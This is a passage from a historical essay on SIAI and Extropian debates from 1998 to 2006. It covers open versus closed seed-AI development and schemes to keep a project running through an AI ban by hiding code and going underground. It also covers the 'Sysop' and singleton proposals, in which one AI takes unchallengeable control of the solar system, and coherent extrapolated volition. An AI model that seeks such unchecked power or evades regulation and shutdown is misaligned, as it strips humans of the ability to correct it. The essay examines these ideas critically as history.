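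Patents worried Yudkowsky more than forks. A US patent lasts twenty years, so if a company patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the nanotechnology deadline would pass before the patent expired. He proposed a licence he called "patentleft", based on copyleft, in which authors keep the copyright to a program so that they can require anyone who passes it on to give it away as well. (He wrote that the BSD licence extends this rule to whole applications, but BSD is permissive, and he was describing the GNU General Public License.) Under patentleft, just by developing a module for Aicore, a company would give every open-source project the right to use its patents on that module. The company could still sell the module and keep the source code private.

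But a licence binds only people who use the software, so a company that found the crucial algorithm without using Aicore would owe the project nothing. For that case, and for lawsuits in general, Yudkowsky proposed that anonymous programmers overseas write the disputed module and put it on Chinese or Russian servers, from which the installer would download it automatically. He admitted that users might still be liable.

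He also planned for a ban on AI. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and expected milder measures such as disclosure rules or an end to government funding. The project would keep backups in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He saw a slight chance that legislators would reconsider if they could see that a ban would only send the industry abroad. In the worst case, the project would go underground and contributors would submit encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the final AI across the internet, largely because such a public operation would attract regulators and protesters.

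The code would probably have survived a ban, since copies are easy to hide. The final run would have been easier to stop because it needed a rented supercomputer. But if no government can shut a project down, nobody else, including the founder, can shut it down after finding a dangerous fault.

### The move to a private team

SIAI was founded in July 2000, and much of the plan was soon obsolete. Yudkowsky said so in a note at the top of the document, in a version last modified on 25 April 2001. He wrote that the institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method, that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. He must have changed his mind between those dates, probably around the autumn of 2000. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, SIAI's co-founder Brian Atkins (2001) warned the Extropians that anything on Yudkowsky's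 site not updated since the previous autumn was "most definitely out of date".

Yudkowsky attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in version 2 of a technical paper. He had announced an early release of the paper in the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*. He now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected. That removed the main reason for openness, which was to have volunteers make up for money that no single project could raise.

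He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI turned out harder than he hoped. This is good evidence that danger wasn't his reason for closing the project. Someone who thought publishing an AI was too dangerous would be unlikely to return to that plan just because the work was going slowly.

### Tymes's case for publishing everything

In the same discussion on the Extropians list, Adrian Tymes (2001) urged Yudkowsky to make use of some publicity SIAI had in April 2001. Tymes, who had built complex systems, thought that notes detailed enough for a stranger to build from were "a practical prerequisite" to building the AI at all. He argued that one person working alone on something so complicated would never finish, and that writing for other people exposes gaps the author can't see while the design is still in his head. His example was his own plasma engine calculator, whose flaws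 he noticed only after posting it to the list.

Tymes also thought there was little time. The publicity might bring the right people within days, and they might make the project real if Yudkowsky quickly gave them all the details. Tymes saw a chance of a few per cent at best that this would lead to a Friendly AI by about 2010 instead of an unfriendly one around 2030 or later.

The plasma engine example is honest but doesn't help Tymes's case much. As far as he knew, nobody else had found the error. Writing the work up was what helped him, and a closed team can do that too. His point about labour was better, although Yudkowsky had made it himself a year earlier and now believed he needed less labour. Tymes also assumed that people with all the details would use them to build the friendly version.

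Tymes had also complained that the plan depended on Flare and that nobody had seen a specification for it. Atkins replied that Flare would be nice to have but was not absolutely necessary, and that SIAI expected to start coding the AI late that year in an existing language, Python.

### Three reasons against open source

On 12 July 2001 a subscriber who signed as Reason asked why SIAI had no project on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source software. Reason asked directly whether ten or twenty part-time programmers could damage the mission, and whether opening the work at this stage would be a bad thing. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, answered that SIAI might open some of its tools but not the AI itself. He used to plan that way, he wrote, but had learned better from reading Raymond. He gave three reasons:

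- Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
- Volunteers are hard to attract without running code that does something impressive, and a general AI might need a huge amount of coding before it did anything.
- Open source suits a loose group of programmers in rough coordination, whereas an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, especially in the early phases.

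These are all points about engineering. Yudkowsky didn't mention what somebody might do with the code, although Reason's questions gave him an obvious chance to do so. His points show only that outsiders would be of little help in building the AI. They don't justify keeping the finished code secret, because a small team can write a program by itself and still publish it.

His account of how he changed his mind is a little odd, because he had already cited Raymond and admitted all three difficulties in the plan. He wrote there that Flare and Aicore were entirely new ideas rather than improvements on existing tools, that volunteers would come only once they could see something working, and that the last stage might require a centralised effort. In 2000 he treated these as problems to manage. By 2001 he thought a small team could do the job, so he no longer had any reason to put up with them.

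Reason replied the same day, arguing that any software project, open or not, is doomed without a design, and that a partly finished tool or framework is enough to attract developers. In Reason's experience, at least 80 per cent of programming time went on filling in what somebody had already specified and prototyped. Reason therefore recommended that SIAI's team design the framework, make it open source, and see who turned up to write the components. Yudkowsky himself had proposed something similar for Aicore.

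Yudkowsky answered that coding a mind would demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that the problem would expand as they worked on it. He allowed that a part-time volunteer might write some isolated piece, but only as a member of a closed-source project. The central disagreement between him and Reason was whether an AI can be divided into parts that strangers can write separately. Yudkowsky had based his first plan on the belief that it can. Neither had much evidence, since neither had built an AI, and Reason admitted to "comparative ignorance".

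### When danger became a reason

People on the lists had noticed the danger of open AI code before the plan was public. In August 1999, Robert Bradbury's *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)* (1999) discussed an open-source "AI@home" that would run on millions of private computers, as SETI@home did to search for alien signals. He liked the idea as a way to escape government control, because he doubted that a government could build a bigger computer than the public could assemble. But he also saw "a thread of darkness" in it, because such an AI would be very hard to control and a single person could remove the safety interlocks and let it modify itself. SIAI did not exist yet, so this version of the argument did not come from the institute.

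Bradbury still supported open source in general. In February 2002 he urged people to choose open-source software for everyday use, as protection against an amoral AI that might spread through closed programs. Yudkowsky replied that open-source security was excellent against other humans but might not make much difference to an AI.

Yudkowsky had seen some of the danger while he still favoured openness. He wrote in the plan that AI in every piece of software could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, and he declined to list in public all the ways it might go wrong. He concluded only that the project shouldn't hurry the spread of AI into all software. By the summer of 2001 he had most of what he needed for a safety argument against publication. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted to SL4 on 5 August, divided the work on a seed AI into three stages. It said that, for safety's sake,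 the builders should assume a hard takeoff could conceivably begin in either of the first two, while much of the AI was still incomplete, and should complete the work on Friendliness before any takeoff started.

Yudkowsky was explaining in what order to build things, and he didn't discuss publication. Still, anyone who accepts his argument ought to be wary of releasing unfinished code, because a stranger might continue the work and leave the Friendliness out. SIAI's stated reasons for closing the project were resources, in the note to the plan, and engineering, in the July posts. Yudkowsky may well have had safety in mind too, so soon after *Creating Friendly AI*, but he didn't say so when someone asked.

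By August 2003 the Extropians were asking outright whether it was safe to spread AI code. The question came up in a thread about a weblog on AI in the programming language Perl. In *Re: Is this safe/prudent?*, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2003) divided the problem into cases by asking whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, whether the initial seed was very hard to build, and how powerful people believed the result would be. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gave eight cases, and he set aside the four without rapid self-improvement.

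If seeds are hard to build, amateurs are unlikely to succeed, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project will win. Publishing source code then matters little, except that it lets knowledgeable outsiders criticise the code. If seeds are easy to build, publication makes sense for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly be safe or will disrupt the world only a little. People who think they can get a powerful AI right should work in secret and hope to be first. Those who think the work is too dangerous for anyone should raise the alarm only if they are happy to see anti-terror raids on AI developers. Sandberg understood Yudkowsky to believe that seeds were possible, powerful and not too hard to build. He wrote that he "would be seriously worried" if he believed seeds were easy to build.

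Sandberg treated the difficulty of building a seed as fixed, but publication can change it. If a seed is hard to build because nobody knows the design, the first team to publish a nearly finished seed makes it easy for everyone else to build one.

His scheme suggests how SIAI's two lines of reasoning might fit together, although this is an inference and not something Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. In January 2000 he thought a seed AI would take a whole industry, and by April 2001 he thought a private team might manage it. The lower estimate meant he needed fewer volunteers. It also made any published code more dangerous, because a small, careless team could also finish the job. In the note to the plan he mentioned only that he would need fewer resources.

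### What became of Flare

Flare was the one part of the plan that SIAI did open. On 16 July 2001, four days after explaining why the AI would stay closed, Yudkowsky posted some preliminary material on Flare and invited programmers to come forward (*PROJ: Flare*, 2001). The invitation included anyone who wanted to play the role for Flare that Larry Wall, the creator of the Perl language, played for Perl. The project had no funding, and a programmer in Atlanta had offered to lead it part-time. SIAI launched it on 23 July, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article.

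The Singularity Institute (2001) named Dmitriy Myshkin as leader on the project's web page and hoped for a first line of code in late August. Myshkin answered only to the board, so Yudkowsky as an individual had no authority over the project. Flare used the Python language's licence, which lets companies build closed products on the code, and did not use patentleft. The institute also warned on the page that the AI team would probably have to write its prototype in Python because Flare wouldn't be ready, which probably did little to motivate volunteers.

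Work on Flare lapsed as SIAI focused more on Friendly AI, and by 2011 the project was inactive. This fits Yudkowsky's point that open source needs running code, since Flare began as a design with no code to run. But it is only one case, and an unfunded language that relied on volunteers might well have failed under any licence.

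## One governing power or many, 1998 to 2006

Yudkowsky gave up on open source but kept the ending of his first plan, in which one AI gains control of the world before anybody can contest it. *Creating Friendly AI* has a short interlude on what such an AI, which Yudkowsky called the Transition Guide, might do next. He expected it to settle "how much of the future should be decided" as well as the future itself. His best guess was that it would become a "Sysop", short for system operator.

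### An operating system for the solar system

A computer's operating system lets each program use its own memory freely but stops it from overwriting another program's. The Sysop would do the same with matter, blocking only coercion. People could use the matter they owned however they wanted, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

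Everyone alive at the time would get a six-billionth of the solar system, and could either move into a computer or stay on Earth, which would be left to people who wanted to keep living with twentieth-century technology. The Sysop would stay on Earth too, out of sight, in case one of them built a mind on a home computer in order to torment it. Yudkowsky worried that minds able to copy themselves might multiply so fast that they became poor within seconds, so he suggested that anyone who created a new person should have to give that person enough computing power to live on.

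In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) he told the Extropians that nearly all the matter in the solar system would be "SysopMatter", including any starship that left it. Colonists' tools would make only more SysopMatter, so no one could escape the Sysop by moving to another star.

Yudkowsky trusted human rulers no more than the other Extropians did. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000) he wrote that such control over matter was too much power for any human or group, "even (or especially)" for the whole planet acting together. He thought people abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for it, and that an AI would have no such tendency. He therefore concluded that the Transition Guide should race to become as powerful as possible. He admitted that this assumed that only humans are corruptible.

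But an AI that isn't corrupt could still be dangerous if it honestly pursued a badly specified goal. Most of the book is about this danger.

He also denied that the programmers would be choosing a world government. He thought that whether to have a Sysop was a factual question that a Friendly AI would answer for itself. If it found that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that depending on just one was unsafe, it would set up several independent civilisations instead. This answers the charge that SIAI wanted to rule the world, but it leaves the decision to the AI at a point when nobody can overrule it. Hardly anybody might even know the decision was coming. Yudkowsky wrote that if a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff, he would want it to call SIAI's specialist in Friendliness. He wanted the specialist to tell nobody else, not even him, unless the public had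 become calm enough about the Singularity to watch it happen.

### The chance of one aggressor

Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of software minds live peacefully in many independent "polises", each with its own operating system. He asked why they stay peaceful. He argued that if every new superhuman AI founds a polis with its own rules, and attack is easier than defence, most of the AIs will be good, but sooner or later an aggressor will appear and swallow everyone without an impregnable defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

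He gave no figures. As an illustration, if each of *n* independent AIs has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for ten AIs, 50 per cent for 69, 63 per cent for a hundred and over 99 per cent for five hundred. A single AI with the same 1 per cent chance of being bad looks far safer than a hundred.

The result for a hundred AIs changes a great deal with the assumptions:

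| Assumption about the hundred AIs | Chance of an aggressor nobody stops |
|---|---|
| All independent, and nobody can stop an aggressor | 63% |
| All independent, and the others stop nine aggressors in ten | 9.5% |
| All independent, and the others stop 99 in 100 | 1% |
| Ten designs with ten copies each, and nobody can stop an aggressor | 9.6% |
| One design, shared by all | 1%, but then all hundred are aggressors |

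So if the others can contain an aggressor 99 times out of 100, a hundred AIs are about as safe as one. Containment is most likely to work late in the sequence, because the seventieth AI would face 69 established powers and the second would face only one. Even a successful defence could involve a terrible war, which the table doesn't count.

The last two rows matter for the argument about openness. If everyone builds from the same published code, all the AIs share its faults, so a hundred of them don't amount to a hundred separate chances of disaster. That makes it less likely that any aggressor will appear, but it also removes the neighbours who might have contained one. A world of many powers is safest when the powers differ enough that they won't all fail together.

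The single power may also be bad, and the chance of that, *q*, is not necessarily 1 per cent. If rival powers don't contain aggressors, a single power is safer as long as *q* is below 63 per cent, which is an easy limit to meet. If they stop nine aggressors in ten, *q* has to be below 9.5 per cent. A careful project might achieve that, but the winner of a race to control everything may not be careful.

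A single power can also go bad later. If the chance of this is 1 per cent in each century, the chance that it happens within a hundred centuries is 63 per cent, by the same formula. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires a Sysop that starts good and stays good more or less for ever. He expected a Friendly AI to preserve its own goals as it improved itself, and a machine may well be better at this than a dynasty or a parliament, but nobody had built a Friendly AI.

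Yudkowsky's second argument covers the case in which defence is easier than attack. No aggressor can then conquer its neighbours, but the ruler of an impregnable polis can create and torture trillions of minds inside it, and nobody outside can stop them. He thought this even worse. A Sysop would prevent it because every polis would run on top of the Sysop, which could intervene.

This would work only if the Sysop got everywhere before anyone had built such a defence, so the argument supports taking control early and completely. The argument also applies to the Sysop itself, since a bad one would be a perfectly defended tyranny over the whole solar system, with nobody outside its control.

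The two arguments, one for a world where attack is easier and one for a world where defence is, leave out a possibility in between. A polis might be able to hold out against any one attacker but not against a large coalition. The coalition could then stop an aggressor and also force its way into a tyranny. Someone who prefers many powers needs the world to be roughly like that, and neither side could say whether it would be.

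### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom had been working on a more general version of the question. In his 1998 *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he suspected that there might not be several competing agents after the Singularity. His word for this was "singleton", and its earliest traceable use is in his post of 8 September 1998, which named the singleton thesis. He defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physical nature and the standards it sets itself. The word must be a little older, because he was quoting a definition he had already given and linked to a "very unfinished" paper about it. In November, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), he was still looking for a good definition and hoping to finish the paper over Christmas.

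Years later, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave a proper account of the idea. The single agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control major features of its territory, including taxation and land allocation. It could be an AI, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or an uploaded human mind that had made itself superintelligent. It need not be one mind or one culture, and those living under it might hardly notice it.

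He even allowed that a moral code could be a singleton. If the code tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat everyone else, and they can recognize each other, people benefit from joining, and eventually everybody might join. Nobody would have designed this singleton, so even an Extropian who believed in spontaneous order could have approved of it.

All these kinds of singleton can solve problems of global coordination. Without one, rival powers may arm against each other although all would prefer not to. They may also race to colonise space and waste most of its resources on getting there first, as Hanson had predicted in a 1998 model. One group might get superintelligence or nanotechnology before the rest and take everything. Bostrom admitted that such a group might itself become a singleton, but thought that one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.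 That is a good reason to negotiate early rather than let the fastest laboratory win.

These problems don't favour an AI over a treaty that all the major powers can enforce. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both, so readers can easily accept the case for some singleton and then feel committed to an AI.

Bostrom's most original argument involves no aggressor. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which he had circulated as a draft in May 2001, he imagined a world of uploads, human minds running on computers. Uploads can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers would outgrow the economy and push incomes down towards the minimum needed to make another copy. Under that pressure, an upload who keeps a mathematical ability for pleasure loses to one who hires it from "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." whenever there are accounts to do. After enough outsourcing, a rich and technically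 brilliant society might have no conscious beings left to enjoy its wealth. In his milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work.

A country that disliked this could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy music and conversation, but the subsidy would slow its growth. Suppose two powers start out equal, and the one that pays the subsidy grows at 2 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. After 500 years, the subsidising power has less than 1 per cent of the total. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could stop it, because a singleton has no competitors.

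Bostrom's argument was conditional. He saw no strong reason to think that evolution would lead this way by default, or that it wouldn't. He also discussed a way for many powers to survive. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those who value pleasure might join the winning side in a war and keep their share, though he pointed out that the victorious alliance would then be a singleton too. The argument gives people little reason to hurry, because this kind of competition takes a long time, except among uploads, and they could negotiate in the meantime. Bostrom treated the question of what to do now as a separate one.

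By 2005 he thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and states to international institutions. The trend is real, but it has never produced a single world power, and empires have broken up as well as formed.

### The case against a single power

Bostrom himself raised some of the best objections to a singleton. When a state ruins its economy, other states overtake it, its citizens emigrate, foreign ideas and inventions come in, and the neighbours show people that life could be better. None of this can happen under a singleton, because there are no other states. A bad government in one country usually ends at some point, but a bad singleton with good enough surveillance, and perhaps mind control, might last for ever. Even a well-meaning singleton would have no neighbours whose success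 might show it where it had gone wrong.

The Extropians had made many of these points by 2001. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to them was to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but a Sysop wouldn't let them do. Jim Fehlinger answered in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) that he had reason to be nervous, because the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients in case they conspired against it. Someone whom Yudkowsky quoted in the same thread asked what would happen if the Sysop got "a little dotty", and whether the clients could leave or unanimously decide to get rid of it. The right to leave is a good answer to the challenge, because it is concrete and the Sysop could hardly grant it without letting somebody set up a private tyranny beyond its reach.

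When another subscriber said that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how confident one was that it would decide correctly. The critics agreed, and argued that no one could correct the Sysop if it decided wrongly.

In August 2001, Atkins defended the idea of a Sysop to a subscriber called Reason. *Re: Stem Cell Debate* (2001) argued that a world of many powers is unstable unless everybody stays equally intelligent and well armed, and that even then some might gang up on one. Atkins also rejected the comparison with central planning, because people under a Sysop would be free to do anything except interfere with others against their will. "All it takes is one Blight to wipe us out," he wrote, referring to the malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels, and he asked what stable state was possible besides a Sysop or total death.

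Sandberg answered in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001) that "stable states are dead states." He preferred a society that keeps growing and changing, with both disasters and countermeasures. He thought an enlightened despot would be as short of information as More's central planner. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the rest of society and grow whenever anything else did, so society would either stop growing or use most of its resources to watch itself. Some threats are also undecidable, meaning no finite computation can tell whether they are dangerous. To be certain of safety, the Sysop would have to confine people to what it already understood. If it then met something it couldn't handle, people might die because it had kept them from spreading out.

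Atkins compared the Sysop to the US constitution, which rules certain things out without limiting what people build on top of it. He asked for an example of an undecidable threat, since he thought the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself to see what it would do. He also thought it could save a "recipe" for each thing it had evaluated. If it found a better arrangement, he thought, it could change its mind and step down.

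Computer science offers an example of sorts, since no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running or ever do some particular harm. But a guard doesn't always need to predict a harm if it can interrupt it. If the Sysop was fast enough, it could let a suspicious program run and stop it when it tried to take someone else's matter. Sandberg's point is therefore stronger against a ruler who promises certainty than against one who promises to act quickly. His point about despots, like More's about planners, is weaker against a rule that only forbids something, although even the Sysop would have to know who had consented to what.

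Watching would still take a lot of resources. In *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), the subscriber Eugen Leitl gave an "off-the cuff" estimate that it would take about 90 per cent of all resources. He assumed that every agent would need its own warden, smarter than the agent, and that the warden would have to model the whole world to see what each action might lead to years later. If wardens used the same resources as the agents they watch, they would take only half of the total, so Leitl's figure implies that a warden uses nine times as much as its agent, a ratio he didn't derive.

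The resources a Sysop needs depend on which crime it is trying to stop. It could spot a laser from outside, but to find a mind in torment inside a private computer, it would have to understand every computation that anyone runs. Preventing perfectly defended tyranny, which was half of the case for having a Sysop, therefore also accounts for much of the resource use and nearly all of the intrusion.

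Others worried about the concentration of power itself. Jeff Bone wrote on SL4, in *Re: Sysop yet again* (2001), that one world-sized system is more exposed to disasters such as a nearby supernova than a scattered swarm of independent units. He objected that it might be impossible to define the "most perfect universe" Atkins had promised in a way everybody could accept. The attacks of 11 September had just shown how readily people lose their civil liberties out of fear, and he thought it dangerous to ask a superhuman power to make the world safe. Yet Bone thought such a power would inevitably take over, and he was rooting for SIAI until somebody had a better plan.

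Supporters of many powers had few such plans. When someone suggested mutual deterrence in March 2000, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) that "it won't work for nano and it sure won't work for Minds." Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge in 1998, wanted a free-market society of minds rather than a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". He had started a project called Hypereconomy to work towards this by modelling how independent agents could coordinate without coercion. Sandberg admitted that his alternative was messy and hard to analyse, and Atkins told him that he bore as much of the burden of proof as SIAI.

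In December 2001, after Bradbury had complained of overlords who grant favours, Yudkowsky lost patience and replied in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He had concluded that some people, including "Extropian Elders", couldn't help picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief. In a message to SL4 that he also forwarded to the Extropians, he called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He argued that if a superintelligence has no wish to boss people about, its motives can protect them as reliably as a law of physics.

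He had dropped the name but kept the argument, maintaining in the SL4 message that if free transhumans turned out to threaten each other, "we know what to do about it". The tribal-chief reply works against Bradbury's point about overlords, but Sandberg's and Leitl's objections did not assume that the Sysop would want to dominate. People trust the laws of physics because they have tested them for centuries, whereas the Sysop's motives would still be new when everyone began to depend on them.

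The choice between one power and many depends mainly on which mistakes people can recover from. If aggressors are slow enough to contain, a world of many powers can survive several bad ones and learn from them, while a single bad ruler would be permanent. If the first successful attack is final, a world of many powers gets no second chance either, and Atkins was right to call such a world a gamble. Hanson's later economic case for gradual, shared progress was partly a reason to expect slower aggressors, and Goertzel's "AI Nanny" was meant to be a temporary guardian.

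### Coherent extrapolated volition

People who accept a single governing power still have to decide what goals it should have. The Sysop's rule against coercion was one programmer's idea of a good society, though Yudkowsky expected the AI to revise it. In May 2004 he proposed keeping the programmers' opinions out of the AI's goals as far as possible. He announced the essay, then called "Collective Volition", in the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), joking that "if I don't hear any objections between now and the Singularity" he would assume that the entire human species agreed.

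*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), or CEV, as the essay was later titled, proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they were wiser, and act on what they agreed about. In Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI considers what all humans now alive would want if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It then does what most of them would predictably want in common. For example, they might all want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about much else.

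In one of the essay's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that the wish comes from hatred and that his other reasons are rationalisations. If he felt less hatred, Fred would be horrified at what he had wanted, so his volition doesn't include the murder.

Under CEV, nobody decides in the ordinary sense, because nobody votes and the programmers aren't supposed to put in their own politics. CEV doesn't require a permanent ruler either. Yudkowsky explained on SL4 in June 2004 that the collective volition would itself decide what code to run, rather than being an external goal for the AI to satisfy, and might choose something other than a Friendly AI. If wiser humans would prefer many independent powers, they would get them. But one AI would first have to be strong enough to carry out the result, so CEV assumes a single power at the start.

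The programmers would also keep more influence than it appears, because they would have to choose whose minds to include, how to make them wiser, in what order, and when to stop. If they included only humans now alive, for instance, animals and future people would count only as far as the living care about them.

*Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, posted to SL4 in August 2005, raised a sharper objection. Extrapolating the same person's values may lead to different end points, depending on the circumstances in which the AI imagines that person growing wiser. The AI could choose the end point that the average human reaches most often. But if that is 40 per cent of the time, with two others at 30 per cent each, the AI would be choosing an outcome that most of the imagined futures did not reach. Yudkowsky had allowed for a "Last Judge", who could review the result and veto it before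 the AI acted on it. The post raised the question of what this person should do if the values didn't converge. A veto would leave the world without a plan, but choosing one of the end points would make the judge the kind of dictator that CEV was meant to replace.

Fred's case is easy because almost everybody disapproves of murder. But suppose he wants to marry someone, and the AI calculates that a wiser Fred wouldn't. He may think the choice is his even if he is wrong. A rule that the AI must leave such choices alone would protect him, but that protection would come from CEV only if the wiser humans would have chosen the rule too.

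Yudkowsky considered the essay out of date almost at once. In the introduction, he predicted that it would last until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and then added that it had taken two days. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought he had confused CEV as a way to start a Friendly AI with CEV as a nice place to live. He also wrote that trying to program CEV with ordinary skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Arbital recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

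Yudkowsky hoped that an impartial rule would remove people's motive for fighting over the AI's first instructions. Hibbard thought CEV was better than SIAI's earlier guidelines, but he complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that it still discounted the politics before the singularity. He had a good point, because the motive disappears only if rivals believe that the programmers will follow the rule. A government that had only a small private team's promise to rely on might seize the project first.

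## Government regulation or the judgement of researchers, 2003

Hibbard wrote in his critique of the collective volition theory that if SIAI built the first true AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten to imprison staff who carried on. He also found it hard to imagine SIAI succeeding before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the Department of Defense. By then he had been arguing for more than two years that politics would determine the goals of the most powerful AIs. He began on 9 May 2003, when he posted an attack on *Creating Friendly AI*, especially its policy chapter, to the SL4 and AGI lists.

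### Who would own the big computers

In that chapter Yudkowsky had trusted the brightest researchers to get Friendliness right. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that the researchers wouldn't decide. He granted that individuals would have the breakthrough ideas and many would want AI to serve everyone. But he argued that they would publish the ideas, sell them or develop them as somebody's employees. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

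The strongest AIs would then run "on the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", while the researchers had $5,000 machines on their desks. A company would give its AI the goal of making profits, and a government would want political and military power. Hibbard thought the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which only a rich organisation could afford to run. He wanted a broad public movement to push elected governments into regulating these organisations, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He took the laws on car safety, household chemicals and pollution as his models.

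In April 2003, at a hearing on nanotechnology, Representative Brad Sherman asked the witnesses when AI would surpass human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, according to the House Science Committee's summary, and one witness hoped it would never happen. Hibbard thought the SL4 discussion of the hearing showed how much people on the list resented the idea of regulation.

He also found loopholes in SIAI's own guidelines, which used the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without strictly defining them. A company could define these words to suit itself and still claim to comply. *Creating Friendly AI* defined friendliness by what an AI would conclude after studying most of humanity, and Hibbard pointed out that until then the programmers were free to choose the values it learned from. These complaints were fair, and Yudkowsky agreed that the book was incomplete and that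 a finished theory would have to specify how to teach the AI.

### Nothing to fight over

Yudkowsky answered the next day. He said little about whether researchers had better intentions than companies or governments, because he thought intentions were mostly irrelevant. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident."

His argument starts from the difficulty of giving an AI any particular set of values. Anyone who knows how to do that also knows how to give it values that fairly represent the whole species, since ways of doing so are fairly easy to think of. Without that knowledge, people will get an AI that does something other than what they thought they had asked for. People who quarrelled over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", since a general who builds an AI to conquer the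 world will instead destroy the world and himself.

Yudkowsky also argued that no one should want to make their own values permanent. America in 1900, which kept women and black people from voting, looks barbaric today, and he thought people in 2003 would almost certainly look barbaric to somebody later. In his view, an AI has to be capable of moral improvement, as people are, and a project that aims for this has no reason to fight for the morality of its own century.

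He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because of the brute-force problem from his policy chapter. He argued that rules wouldn't help people who built an AI without understanding it. He could imagine rules simple enough for anybody to follow safely, "perhaps handed down from after the Singularity", but he couldn't write them. Any guidelines he could write would make a project safe only if its researchers understood enough to have written the same ones themselves. On forcing someone to build a Friendly AI, he wrote, "No way. Not a chance." He thought people who did understand wouldn't need to be forced, and that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would understand the prisoner's dilemma well enough to find a way to cooperate with rivals.

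All this assumes that a builder either knows enough to make an AI good or cannot control it at all. But people with no theory of morality might build an AI that reliably does what its owner asks, and nobody in 2003 could show that this was impossible. If they did, there would be a great deal to fight over, and Hibbard was right to ask who would own the AI.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumed that people with the necessary understanding would be decent. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Andrei Sakharov, however, understood hydrogen bombs as well as almost anyone and still helped build them for the Soviet government, before becoming one of its best-known critics.

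Conflicts of interest can also cause accidents, because rivals in a hurry cut corners. Hibbard wrote later that month that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety "for mildly selfish motives". If he was right, a law that only slowed the race could prevent accidents, even if no inspector understood the designs. Yudkowsky did not address this point in his reply.

### Six assumptions

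Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics came from a different picture of AI. He listed six assumptions that he saw in it and rejected them all:

1. AIs are just very powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has access to much the same theory and type of AI.
3. There is no seed AI, no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time, as everyone's technology improves at about the same rate.
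4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell what the AI's morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Some variables in the design make an important difference to society, and government workers can understand them. Society and the builders want different settings, and society gains more by getting its way than it loses by overruling people who are more competent.

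The assumptions about computing power and gradual arrival have held up better so far than Yudkowsky expected.

On 11 May, Hibbard denied making about half the assumptions on the list. He said he had never claimed that the goals were short-term or that building a safe AI was easy, and he asked where Yudkowsky had got the idea that he denied self-improvement. He defended the sixth assumption, because an AI built for profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill many people.

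He partly accepted the second one. He wrote that power depends on algorithms as well as hardware, but that important algorithms had proved "impossible to keep secret for any length of time" and powerful organisations would certainly get them. The history of cryptography supports this. Mathematicians working for the British government had discovered public-key encryption by 1973 and kept it secret, but American academics published their own version within about four years. If AI is similar, a private team like SIAI's can't count on keeping a long lead, however careful it is.

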